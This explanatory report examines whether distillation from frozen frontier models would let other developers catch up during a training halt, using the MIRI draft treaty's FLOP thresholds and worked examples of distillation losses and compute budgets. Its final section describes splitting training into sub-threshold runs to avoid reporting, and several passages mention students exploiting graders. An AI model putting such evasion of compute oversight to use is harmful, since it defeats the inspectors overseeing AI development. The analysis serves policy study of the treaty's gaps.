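# Catching up by distillation while frontier AI training is halted

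## A training halt, distillation and the catch-up argument

A training halt is an agreed or imposed stop to the training of AI models above a set size. The people who propose one mostly fear that developers will otherwise build systems nobody can control. During a halt, the leading developers cannot make stronger models, but their existing models usually stay in use, and other developers can train their own models on the outputs of those models. This practice, called distillation, can cost far less than building an equally able model from scratch, which suggests that other developers would catch up with the leaders during a halt. How serious this risk is depends on how much capability distillation can transfer, what it costs, and what the rules of the halt allow.

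### Frontier models, compute and distillation

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. General-purpose systems, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions, write computer code and carry out long tasks. Developers train a model by having computers adjust billions of numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, until its output fits a very large body of examples. The first stage, pre-training, uses broad data, usually takes the most computing power and produces a base model. Smaller post-training stages then shape what the model can do, including whether it follows instructions or works through a hard problem step by step.

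Training runs are usually measured by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) they take, each a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 of these a second. Frontier training takes thousands of such chips.

Most proposals for a halt set their limit in FLOP, a measure of compute, because a developer can state the amount in advance and an inspector can check it. Limiting what the finished model can do would make more sense, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer this. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so compute serves as a stand-in. Compute is also hard to hide because so few companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese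 firm TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest features.

In the policy debate, distillation means any training of one model on text that another has generated, which now includes much ordinary practice. Suppose a small company has a mediocre model and wants it to find errors in computer programs. The company sends 100,000 faulty programs to a stronger model that another firm sells access to, and saves the replies, each with an explanation and a repaired program. It then trains its own model to give the same replies to the same programs. The stronger model is the teacher and the company's model is the student. The company never sees the teacher's weights or training data.

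### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, is the most detailed proposal for a halt. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely. They think that could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and hold a veto over its decisions, and other states would join later. The draft is built around a set of thresholds.

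| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | above 10^24 FLOP | ban |
| Post-training, including any further training of a model older than the agreement | above 10^23 FLOP | ban |
| Training of either kind, below the bans | above 10^22 FLOP | advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Small training runs | below 10^22 FLOP | no report or approval |
| Running an existing model | no FLOP limit | allowed, with checks on large groups of chips |

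Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week of continuous use to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The draft would require anyone with more than sixteen to keep them in monitored facilities. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP quickly, but would find it impractical to reach the ban at 10^24.

The upper threshold is low enough that the draft would have forbidden DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024 that took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because the compute needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year as methods improve. At that rate, a model that needs 3×10^24 FLOP today would need 10^24 a year from now, so a fixed cap would allow stronger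 models every year. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. It would prohibit or control work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, but would leave narrow applications such as medical diagnosis alone.

Existing models would face looser restrictions. Companies could keep selling access to them, and anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, could keep running it. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. Many of their weights were public or likely to become so, and inspectors could not recall weights once they were public. Scher and colleagues think the coalition could still stop people from modifying such models heavily, which is the purpose of the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May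 2026, keeps the same numbers.

### Stopping and slowing

Other proposals from 2026 stop short of a halt, though they are easy to mistake for one. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support joint work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signatories want the ability to slow down but do not ask anyone to use it yet. They note that a single company or country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone.

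The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* appeared the same month. It describes Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor reported it as a call for a temporary pause of frontier research. The plan does begin with a pause, but it is mostly a slowdown, because training then resumes at a slower pace under joint rules, with the research open to view. Unusually, Plan A also aims to let other developers catch up under supervision. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists the plan's four principles, one of which is to let several companies in several countries reach comparable levels of ability, so that no single project builds an overwhelming lead.

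Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In September, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that proves possible. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training." His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It asks instead for legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds its own successors. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

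The catch-up argument also matters for the slowdowns. Amodei expects coordinated pacing to allow more time for safety work while the United States keeps its lead. That expectation is sound only if followers cannot use the same time to catch up.

### The catch-up argument

Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The leading developers stop building stronger models.
2. The models they have already built stay available to others.
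3. A trailing developer can train a student on the outputs of those models for much less than it would cost to reach the same ability without them.
4. The rules of the halt permit the student's training, or the people who enforce the rules do not see it.
5. So the gap between the leaders and the followers closes.

The third premise matters largely because of the compute cap. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a follower may train a new model with less than a tenth of the compute used for any of these. It therefore cannot catch up by matching the leaders' compute, as it might if training were unrestricted. It can look for better methods, which the MIRI draft would largely forbid, or distill the models the leaders trained before the cap.

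The catch-up argument assumes that the leaders stop advancing. Inspectors could test this by checking how the large chip clusters are used, and evaluators could give the leaders' models the same tests every year. The scores might still rise slowly. Under the MIRI draft, a leading company could post-train its old models with up to 10^23 FLOP, subject to approval above 10^22. Scher and colleagues also expect that new ways of prompting could make an old model perform much better on some tests. If the leaders' models improve in these ways, followers have to catch up with models that are still getting better, though more slowly than before.

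**The old models stay available.** Much of the evidence here is legal and commercial: the text of the agreement, the terms on which companies sell access, and the list of models whose weights are already public. But availability comes in degrees. Many current models write out a long chain of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Google's Gemini at first showed users these traces and then quickly hid them, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* gives fear of distillation as the likely reason. A teacher model that shows its answers but hides its traces is still partly available, and experiments can measure how much worse its students turn out.

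The most disputed premise is that **the student's training is cheap and effective**. A clean test would train two copies of the same base model with equal compute, one on a teacher's outputs and the other on data from elsewhere. It would then score both on problems that neither the teacher's developer nor the student's had seen. It would also count the cost of the base model, which price comparisons tend to leave out.

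Most of the public argument rests on weaker evidence, the performance of Chinese models whose makers are accused of distilling American ones. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 said that such models fall short of the originals overall but look comparable on select benchmarks, at a fraction of the cost. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied a day later that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the cybersecurity abilities of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Both could be right about different models. Neither observation shows what distillation contributed, because a strong Chinese model may owe its strength to its makers' own work. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that text from frontier models gives a student an efficient start in reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese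 progress, which would not stop if access were lost.

If that is correct, only a weaker version of the third premise holds. Distillation would help a follower improve but would not bring it to the frontier. This weaker premise would not support the full conclusion well, at least under a cap that also limits the follower's own efforts.

**The rules permit the training, or nobody detects it.** Testing this claim requires comparing the compute used in real distillation runs with the halt's thresholds, and asking what an inspector could observe. Under the MIRI draft, a developer need not report a run below 10^22 FLOP. Above that threshold, the developer must hand over all its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. Inspectors could then see that the text came from another model, but they would not necessarily object. Scher and colleagues count data generation among the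 methods used to create frontier models, and they would let monitored runs use only techniques from an approved list. The coalition's technical body could in principle leave distillation off that list. The weak point is runs below the reporting threshold, and how much they matter depends on how many FLOP it takes to train a good student model.

Even if all four premises hold, a student might match its teacher on well-known benchmarks but fail on longer or less familiar work, so the claim that the gap "closes" needs qualifying. A government worried about cyberattacks would learn little from a benchmark average about whether the student can break into a real network. The argument also shows, at most, that the follower can match the teacher. Surpassing the teacher would require another source of improvement, which the four premises do not provide.

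### The race as it runs now

There is plenty of evidence about how far followers trail when frontier training has not been halted. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. By that index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months, amid export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

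These followers have much less to spend. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Distillation is one possible explanation for why the followers are only months behind despite this gap.

However, a halt would affect a follower's lag in months differently from its gap in ability. Suppose the leaders gain 12 points a year on some scale and a follower reaches each level seven months after them. The follower is always 7 points behind. Even if it copies well, it is copying models that the leaders are about to replace. If the leaders slow to 6 points a year and the lag stays at seven months, the gap shrinks to 3.5 points. If the leaders stop, the gap disappears after seven months.

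The problem is the assumption that the lag stays the same. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that anyone planning a slowdown should ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. They distinguish what Chinese developers produce with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, the use of American models in research, and distillation. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it looks comparatively easy to fix. A slowdown would affect these sources unequally. Smuggled chips, for example, would lose much of their value in a country that had accepted a compute cap and inspections, but not in one that had agreed to no limit.

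So it matters a great deal who has stopped training. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. That company could train at any scale it could afford, whether or not it could distill from an American model. In a joint halt, it could still distill from an American model, but a cap would limit the scale of its training.

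## How one model is trained on another's outputs

A language model writes one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Distillation techniques differ mainly in what information from the teacher they use to train the student. Some use all the probabilities, some use only the tokens the teacher chose, and some use only the teacher's assessment of tokens the student chose. Each technique requires a certain kind of access to the teacher, so a follower could not choose freely among them during a halt.

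### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean at Google gave distillation its name and standard form. They wanted small models that needed little computation to run but were nearly as accurate as large ones. They noticed that the probabilities a trained model assigns to wrong answers carry information that the correct label leaves out. For example, an image classifier shown a photograph of a BMW might assign only a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but that probability is still many times larger than the one it assigns to "carrot".

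The developer starts with a set of texts, runs the teacher over them and records its probabilities at every position. The student reads the same texts and produces probabilities of its own, and training shrinks the difference. In both models the probabilities come from raw scores called logits, one per token. For a token i with logit z_i,

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so that the small ones become large enough to influence training. The student trains at the same raised temperature and goes back to 1 afterwards. If p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the loss at one position, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

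L = T² × KL(p‖q) = T² × Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is zero only when the two are identical. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at higher temperatures. Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss as a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that does not depend on the student. Where they knew the correct answer, they added a second, lower-weighted term that rewards the student for giving it.

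Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the models have to continue "The doctor listened to the patient's". The teacher's logits for "heart", "chest" and "piano" are 4, 2 and 0. The student's are 2, 1 and 1, so it gives "heart" the highest probability but gives "chest" and "piano" the same probability.

| Next word | Teacher, T = 1 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
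| heart | 0.867 | 0.576 | 0.665 | 0.452 |
| chest | 0.117 | 0.212 | 0.245 | 0.274 |
| piano | 0.016 | 0.212 | 0.090 | 0.274 |

At T = 2 the KL divergence is 0.665 × log(0.665/0.452) + 0.245 × log(0.245/0.274) + 0.090 × log(0.090/0.274), or about 0.13. Multiplying by four gives a loss of 0.52. This loss pushes each of the student's logits by T × (p_i − q_i), which is +0.43 for "heart", −0.06 for "chest" and −0.37 for "piano". If the student had trained only on the correct word, "heart", the pushes would have been +0.42 for "heart" and −0.21 for each of the others, so "chest", which is also a good answer, would have been pushed down as much as "piano".

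Hinton and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another run they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It then answered "3" too rarely, but once they corrected for that, it recognised 98.6 percent of the threes in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits.

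The teacher and student language models have to split text into the same tokens, or the developer has to work out how their vocabularies correspond.

### Fine-tuning on the teacher's text

Developers who train on another company's model usually have only its answers. They fine-tune the student on those, as the small company with the 100,000 faulty programs did. For a question x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, training minimises

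L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Each token of the answer adds a penalty, which is larger when the student gave that token a lower probability. If the teacher wrote "heart" in the example, the student's penalty is −log 0.576, or 0.55. If it wrote "chest", the penalty is 1.55. Developers use the same loss to train models on human-written text. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) compares the main techniques and treats this one as ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples from a teacher.

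Training a student on the teacher's words alone, without its probabilities, loses less information than it might seem. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that sampled answers give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities, so both methods train the student toward the same probabilities. If the teacher completed the sentence about the doctor 1,000 times, it would write "heart" about 867 times, "chest" about 117 times and "piano" about 16 times. A student trained on all 1,000 completions would end up near those proportions. A company that hides its model's probabilities therefore makes copying slower and more expensive, because the copyist has to collect more answers, but it does not change the limit on what the student can learn.

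Hiding the reasoning is a more serious obstacle. The answer to a competition math problem may be a single number, and a student model trained only on that number gets almost no information about how to reach it. A written chain of reasoning can be thousands of tokens long, and the student can train on every one of them.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its first major reasoning model, describes the best-known method of this kind. DeepSeek's engineers collected a large set of problems and had a partly trained version of R1 answer each one several times, with its reasoning written out. They kept only the correct answers. They used fixed rules to check problems with a definite result, and for some of the others they had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the answer with a reference solution. They also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to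 read. This left about 600,000 worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming. The engineers added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, translation and factual questions, many of them from DeepSeek-V3's training data. The full set contains roughly 4.3 billion tokens, an average of 5,355 per example.

The students were existing open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek only fine-tuned them, for two or three passes over the 800,000 examples, although its engineers expected that adding reinforcement learning would improve them substantially. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.) The method requires no access to the teacher's weights or probabilities, so anyone who could have bought 800,000 answers with the reasoning visible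 could have used it.

The main weakness of this method is that the student studies only text the teacher wrote. When the student writes for itself, it makes mistakes the teacher would never have made, and then has to continue a kind of text it has not seen in training. One early error can lead to others, and this problem is worst in long answers. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. It also cites earlier work in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy.

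### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation deals with this weakness by training the student on text it generates itself. The term "on-policy" comes from reinforcement learning and means that a model learns from its own attempts. One round of training goes as follows.

1. The student receives a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer, without writing anything, and computes the probability it would have given to each token the student chose.
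3. The training program compares this with the probability the student gave to the same token.
4. It adjusts the student so that tokens the teacher found improbable become rarer.

The quantity to minimise is the KL divergence with the two models swapped, known as the reverse KL:

KL(q‖p) = average over the student's own tokens of [log q(y_t) − log p(y_t)]

In the example about the doctor, at T = 1, a student that writes "piano" receives a penalty of log(0.212/0.016), or about 2.6. The penalty is 0.59 for "chest" and −0.41 for "heart". The negative penalty is a reward, because the teacher gives "heart" a higher probability than the student does. The average penalty, weighted by how often the student picks each word, is 0.44.

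Swapping the models in the KL divergence changes what the student learns when it is too small to copy everything. The ordinary, forward KL penalizes the student most for ruling out things the teacher might write, so the student spreads its probability widely and sometimes writes things the teacher never would. The reverse KL penalizes it most for writing such things, so it settles on a narrower range of answers to which the teacher gives high probability. Agarwal and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the task, and that the reverse KL reduces variety somewhat. Their students, small language models with between 77 million and 800 million parameters, improved roughly twice as much when they learned from their own writing as with the older methods.

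In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small model had to work out how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as plain arithmetic and missed that the ice would have melted. A much larger model then scored the answer. It gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the wrong lines of thought, and almost no penalty to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from what came before. Reinforcement learning with a single reward at the end would have shown that the answer was wrong, but not where the reasoning went wrong.

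The student has to be fairly good already, because the teacher can only reinforce the right kind of step if the student sometimes produces it. Thinking Machines Lab therefore first fine-tuned its student on 400,000 worked solutions. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success. The two models need compatible patterns of thinking, and the teacher has to offer capabilities that the student did not encounter in its earlier training. A teacher can score higher than the student and still fail the second condition, so the most capable model available to a follower may not be the best one to learn from.

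### Merging specialists

In 2026 many laboratories use on-policy distillation to combine the skills of several of their own models. When a developer trains one model by reinforcement learning in mathematics, then programming, then office tasks, the model tends to lose skills from each stage during the next. To avoid this, developers make several copies of the model, train each copy in one field, and use them all as teachers for a single student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview on the site where many developers publish their models, notes that these teachers are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model. Each teacher is better than the student only in its own specialty.

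*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the method in most detail. DeepSeek dropped the stage of mixed reinforcement learning that it had used for the previous model and distilled more than ten specialists into one student instead. The loss is a weighted sum of the reverse KL to each specialist:

L = Σ_i w_i × KL(student‖specialist_i)

Other developers send each question to a single specialist. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, each with 250 billion parameters. They did not all fit on the chips at once, so the developers kept copies in ordinary memory and loaded each one when a question required it. *Motif 3* (2026) reports seven specialists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and carrying out tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

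Developers disagree about how many of the teacher's probabilities the student needs. DeepSeek's engineers compare the two models' probabilities across the whole vocabulary, because they found that using only the chosen token's probability gives noisy signals and often makes training unstable. Motif 3's developers built a version that used the whole vocabulary, but chose to train on only the chosen token's probability. They merged seven specialist models this way, so the full set of probabilities seems helpful but not necessary.

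Training on text may be fairly effective here too. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites a finding that plain fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers can recover most of the gain if the specialists have stayed close to the student. A rival's closed model is unlikely to be that close to the student.

When a developer writes of "distillation" in 2026, it is often describing how it combined its own models, so the word alone is not evidence that it used a competitor's. A follower that merges its own specialist models gains nothing from frontier models unless one helped train those specialists.

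### The teacher as grader, filter and task writer

A strong model can also help to train another without supplying any text for it to imitate. As a grader, the teacher reads the student's answers, often next to a reference solution or a list of criteria, and returns a mark. The student then goes through reinforcement learning to raise its average mark. DeepSeek's method for R1 compares several answers to one question with each other. If r_i is the mark for answer i, the weight that answer gets in training is

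A_i = (r_i − mean of the marks) / standard deviation of the marks

Suppose the student writes 16 answers to a question, and the grader gives four of them a 1 for passing and the rest a 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one a weight of −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the scores are equal and the student learns nothing from the question.

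A score gives the student far less information than a worked solution, and the student can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. For qualities such as helpfulness, which no rule can check, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in shuffled order. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner and trained a separate scoring model on 66,000 of them. Training R1 against such scores for too long raised them without improving its answers, so DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

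Using a teacher model to filter data or write tasks is less conspicuous. DeepSeek-V3 acted as a filter when its checks on solutions to hard problems decided what went into the 800,000 examples. For task writing, DeepSeek took 7,655 problems from two programming contests whose official tests were not public, and had DeepSeek-V2.5 write programs that generate test cases. DeepSeek used known correct solutions to weed out faulty tests, then known wrong solutions to find which of the remaining tests could catch an error. DeepSeek-V2.5 was older and weaker than the model it helped to train, so a teacher that writes tasks does not have to be stronger than its student.

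In its *Issue Brief* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists several of these uses among the ways to copy a closed model without permission. The Forum says copyists ask a strong model to criticise and improve a chain of reasoning, or to explain in full how it arrived at a grade. They can also train a third model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and then train the student until the third model can no longer tell them apart. Each of these methods also has harmless uses, the Forum adds, which makes abuse hard to spot. A follower may not need a rival's model to grade answers. For DeepSeek-V4, one model learned both to answer questions and to grade the answers, with only a small amount of human annotation.

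### What access each technique needs

| Technique | Access to the teacher | Closed service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | text only | yes | yes |
| Grading, filtering, writing tasks | text only | yes | yes |
| Fine-tuning on written reasoning | visible reasoning | at most a summary on Claude | yes, if the model writes it out |
| Matching probabilities | token probabilities, ideally for the whole vocabulary | a few, on some models | yes |
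| On-policy distillation | probabilities for text the student wrote | generally no | yes |
| Matching internal activations | full weights | no | yes |

The last row describes training a student to reproduce the numbers inside the teacher as well as its output. The Frontier Model Forum mentions this as a method for companies working with their own or openly licensed models. In practice, DeepSeek's way of merging specialist models also depends on having the weights. Storing probabilities for more than 100,000 tokens at every position would take too much space, so the engineers save the teacher's last internal state and recompute the probabilities during the student's training.

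A closed service supplies much less. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, says that Claude's raw reasoning is not available under any setting. The newest models return no reasoning by default. Customers can request a summary, written by a different model, but they pay for the full reasoning either way. Several models may also refuse requests to reproduce their reasoning in the answer. A provider can also withdraw access to the reasoning when it releases a new model. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models that followed return a summary.

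Probabilities are even harder to get. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reported that they could get the 20 most probable tokens at each position from GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. A contributor to another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, wrote that OpenAI had not supplied probabilities for any of its reasoning models since the first, o1-preview. Twenty tokens would cover most of the probability at a typical position, but their probabilities are for text that OpenAI's model wrote, and on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote.

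So a follower during a halt could use every technique on an open-weight teacher if it had enough chips to run the model. From a closed teacher it could get answers, grades and new tasks, and perhaps summaries of reasoning. The catch-up argument is therefore technically strongest where the teacher's weights are public, but the leading companies' frontier models are mostly closed.

### What an unchanging teacher can still give

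A halt would freeze the teacher's weights, but the teacher could keep producing new training material. A follower can write new questions, or have the teacher write them, and collect the teacher's answers. It can also ask the same question many times and keep the best answer. In on-policy distillation, the student's mistakes change as it improves, and the same teacher can score the new mistakes just as it scored the old ones.

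The returns diminish, however. Thinking Machines Lab found that a student's later gains from a teacher's text took much more training than its first. Both KL losses also reach zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, after which more questions won't improve the student.

The limit on the student's performance is a little higher than the teacher's usual performance. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition on a single try, but 90.0 percent at least once in 64 tries. If a teacher solves a problem with probability s on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − s)^k. For a problem it solves one time in 20, 64 tries give a 96 percent chance. A follower that can recognise the correct solution can train the student on it, and the student may come to solve such problems more reliably than the teacher does. More tries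 do not help with a problem the teacher never solves, because s is zero.

Better instructions can also improve a model's output without changing its weights. According to Hugging Face, Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, used this to train its Composer 2.5 model. Its engineers gave the model a hint about how to behave and used the hinted version to teach the same model without the hint, which learned to behave that way without being told. A follower could do the same with a frozen frontier model if it had the weights, or collect the model's answers to hinted questions if it did not. Hints can only bring out abilities the teacher already has, including ones it rarely shows. A developer can train a student to surpass its teacher by using automatic checks, such as running the student's programs or comparing its results with known answers.

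## How much compute a student needs and how a cap counts it

A compute cap affects distillation only if training a student takes enough compute to reach the cap. Developers estimate the size of a training run from the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens it trains on:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. A model that only writes text skips the backward step, so

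generation FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Both formulas leave out the compute used to relate each token to the ones before it, which becomes significant in very long texts. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those active parameters count. DeepSeek-R1, for example, uses 37 billion per token, a small share of its total. A token counts again each time the student is trained on it, so three passes over the same text take three times as much compute as one.

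### Three training runs

Epoch AI puts the text needed to distill R1 at about 4 billion tokens, close to the size of DeepSeek's own set. For a student with 32 billion parameters, one pass over that text takes

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7×10^20 FLOP

This is one thirteenth of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft would require developers to start reporting runs. If H100s calculate with 8-bit numbers at half their top speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, 16 of them take 7.3 days to reach 10^22. The same 16 chips would train this student in about 13 hours. DeepSeek actually made two or three passes over 4.3 billion tokens. Three passes would take 2.5×10^21 FLOP, or just under two days, and the developer still would not have to report the run.

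Epoch AI thinks the Chinese developer MiniMax may have been able to gather a much larger collection of teacher text, 100 billion tokens, from its exchanges with Claude. Training the same student on that much text takes 1.9×10^22 FLOP, or two weeks on 16 H100s. The run would need approval because it exceeds 10^22 FLOP, but it is well below the 10^23 FLOP at which post-training is banned. The developer could avoid needing approval by discarding the weaker half of the text, since a student of this size can train on 52 billion tokens before it reaches 10^22 FLOP.

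Both of these students start from an already trained base model. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student started from Qwen2.5, a generation of models that Alibaba reported pre-training on 18 trillion tokens. Repeating this pre-training for a model of the same size would take 3.5×10^24 FLOP, three and a half times the draft's limit for a new model. A model of this size would exceed the 10^24 limit with anything above 5.2 trillion tokens, so the exact token count matters little here.

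| Run | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-parameter student, 4 billion teacher tokens | 7.7×10^20 | 13 hours | no report |
| Same student, 100 billion teacher tokens | 1.9×10^22 | 2 weeks | report and approval |
| Pre-training the base model, 18 trillion tokens | 3.5×10^24 | 7 years | ban |

So catching up with little compute requires an existing base model as well as a teacher. The base model in this example took 4,500 times as much compute as the smallest distillation run. The student learns how to work through problems from the teacher's 4 billion tokens, but it learned language, facts and programming from the 18 trillion tokens used to train the base model. A follower that had no base model when the halt began could legally train a smaller one. Training one with 7 billion parameters on the same 18 trillion tokens would take 7.6×10^23 FLOP,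 which the draft allows with approval, though a student that small retains less of its teacher's ability. Most followers would do better to download an open-weight base model from before the halt.

### What fits on sixteen chips

The MIRI draft limits the combined memory of an unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. This constrains the student more than the chips' speed does. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its next change, and running averages of earlier changes, so a 32-billion-parameter student takes up about 510 gigabytes. At most, a student of about 80 billion parameters would fit, and in practice the limit is lower because the text being processed also takes up memory. Developers can partly get around this limit by training only a small set of added parameters.

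The teacher can be much larger than the student, since running a model takes far less memory than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the leading open models' weights at about one terabyte, which would just fit in the chips' memory. R1 needs 3×10^20 FLOP to write 4 billion tokens. Chips are less efficient at writing text than at training, so suppose they run at a tenth of the speed. They would finish the text in 52 hours and could then start training the student on it. If the developer discarded three of every four answers, as DeepSeek discarded wrong ones, the whole project would take about nine days.

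There would also be compute left for reinforcement learning. Writing each token of an attempt takes the student about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. After the 4-billion-token distillation run, a 32-billion-parameter student could write and learn from another 36 billion tokens before the total reached 10^22 operations. At 5,000 tokens per attempt, that is about seven million attempts.

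### What counts as one run

The MIRI draft counts any further training of a pre-halt model as post-training, which it limits to 10^23 FLOP. A developer therefore cannot claim that an old base model's pre-training was unfinished and continue training it up to 10^24 FLOP. Within the post-training limit, a 32-billion-parameter student can train on up to 520 billion tokens of teacher text.

The draft does not, however, count the base model's own training toward the student's total. A student built on Qwen2.5 could end up with 3.6×10^24 FLOP of training including the base model's, more than three times the cap for any new model. This is consistent with the draft leaving public weights in use.

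The draft is less clear about how to count the teacher's compute. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. A teacher that generates answers for later use does not change any model's parameters, so its compute would probably not count. In on-policy distillation, the student generates text and the teacher scores it while the training program is running, and an inspector could reasonably count both. For a 32-billion-parameter student and a teacher the size of R1, counting both would raise the total from 192 billion operations per token to 330 billion. Developers would then have a reason to collect the teacher's text first and train on it afterwards, even where on-policy distillation works better. They could not reduce the count by using lower-precision numbers, because the draft uses the higher of the raw number of operations and their 16-bit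 equivalent.

The thresholds also apply to each run separately. Suppose a developer trains a student on 47 billion tokens, stops at 9×10^21 FLOP and starts a new run from the saved model. Ten such runs would take 66 days in total on 16 H100s and use 9×10^22 FLOP, nearly the whole post-training allowance, but none of them would reach the reporting threshold. Inspectors would have some grounds to object, because the draft's definition of a training run includes curriculum training (a planned series of lessons) and large searches in which a developer trains many versions to find the best settings. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds. But the draft's articles on definitions and training give no rule for when two runs count as one.

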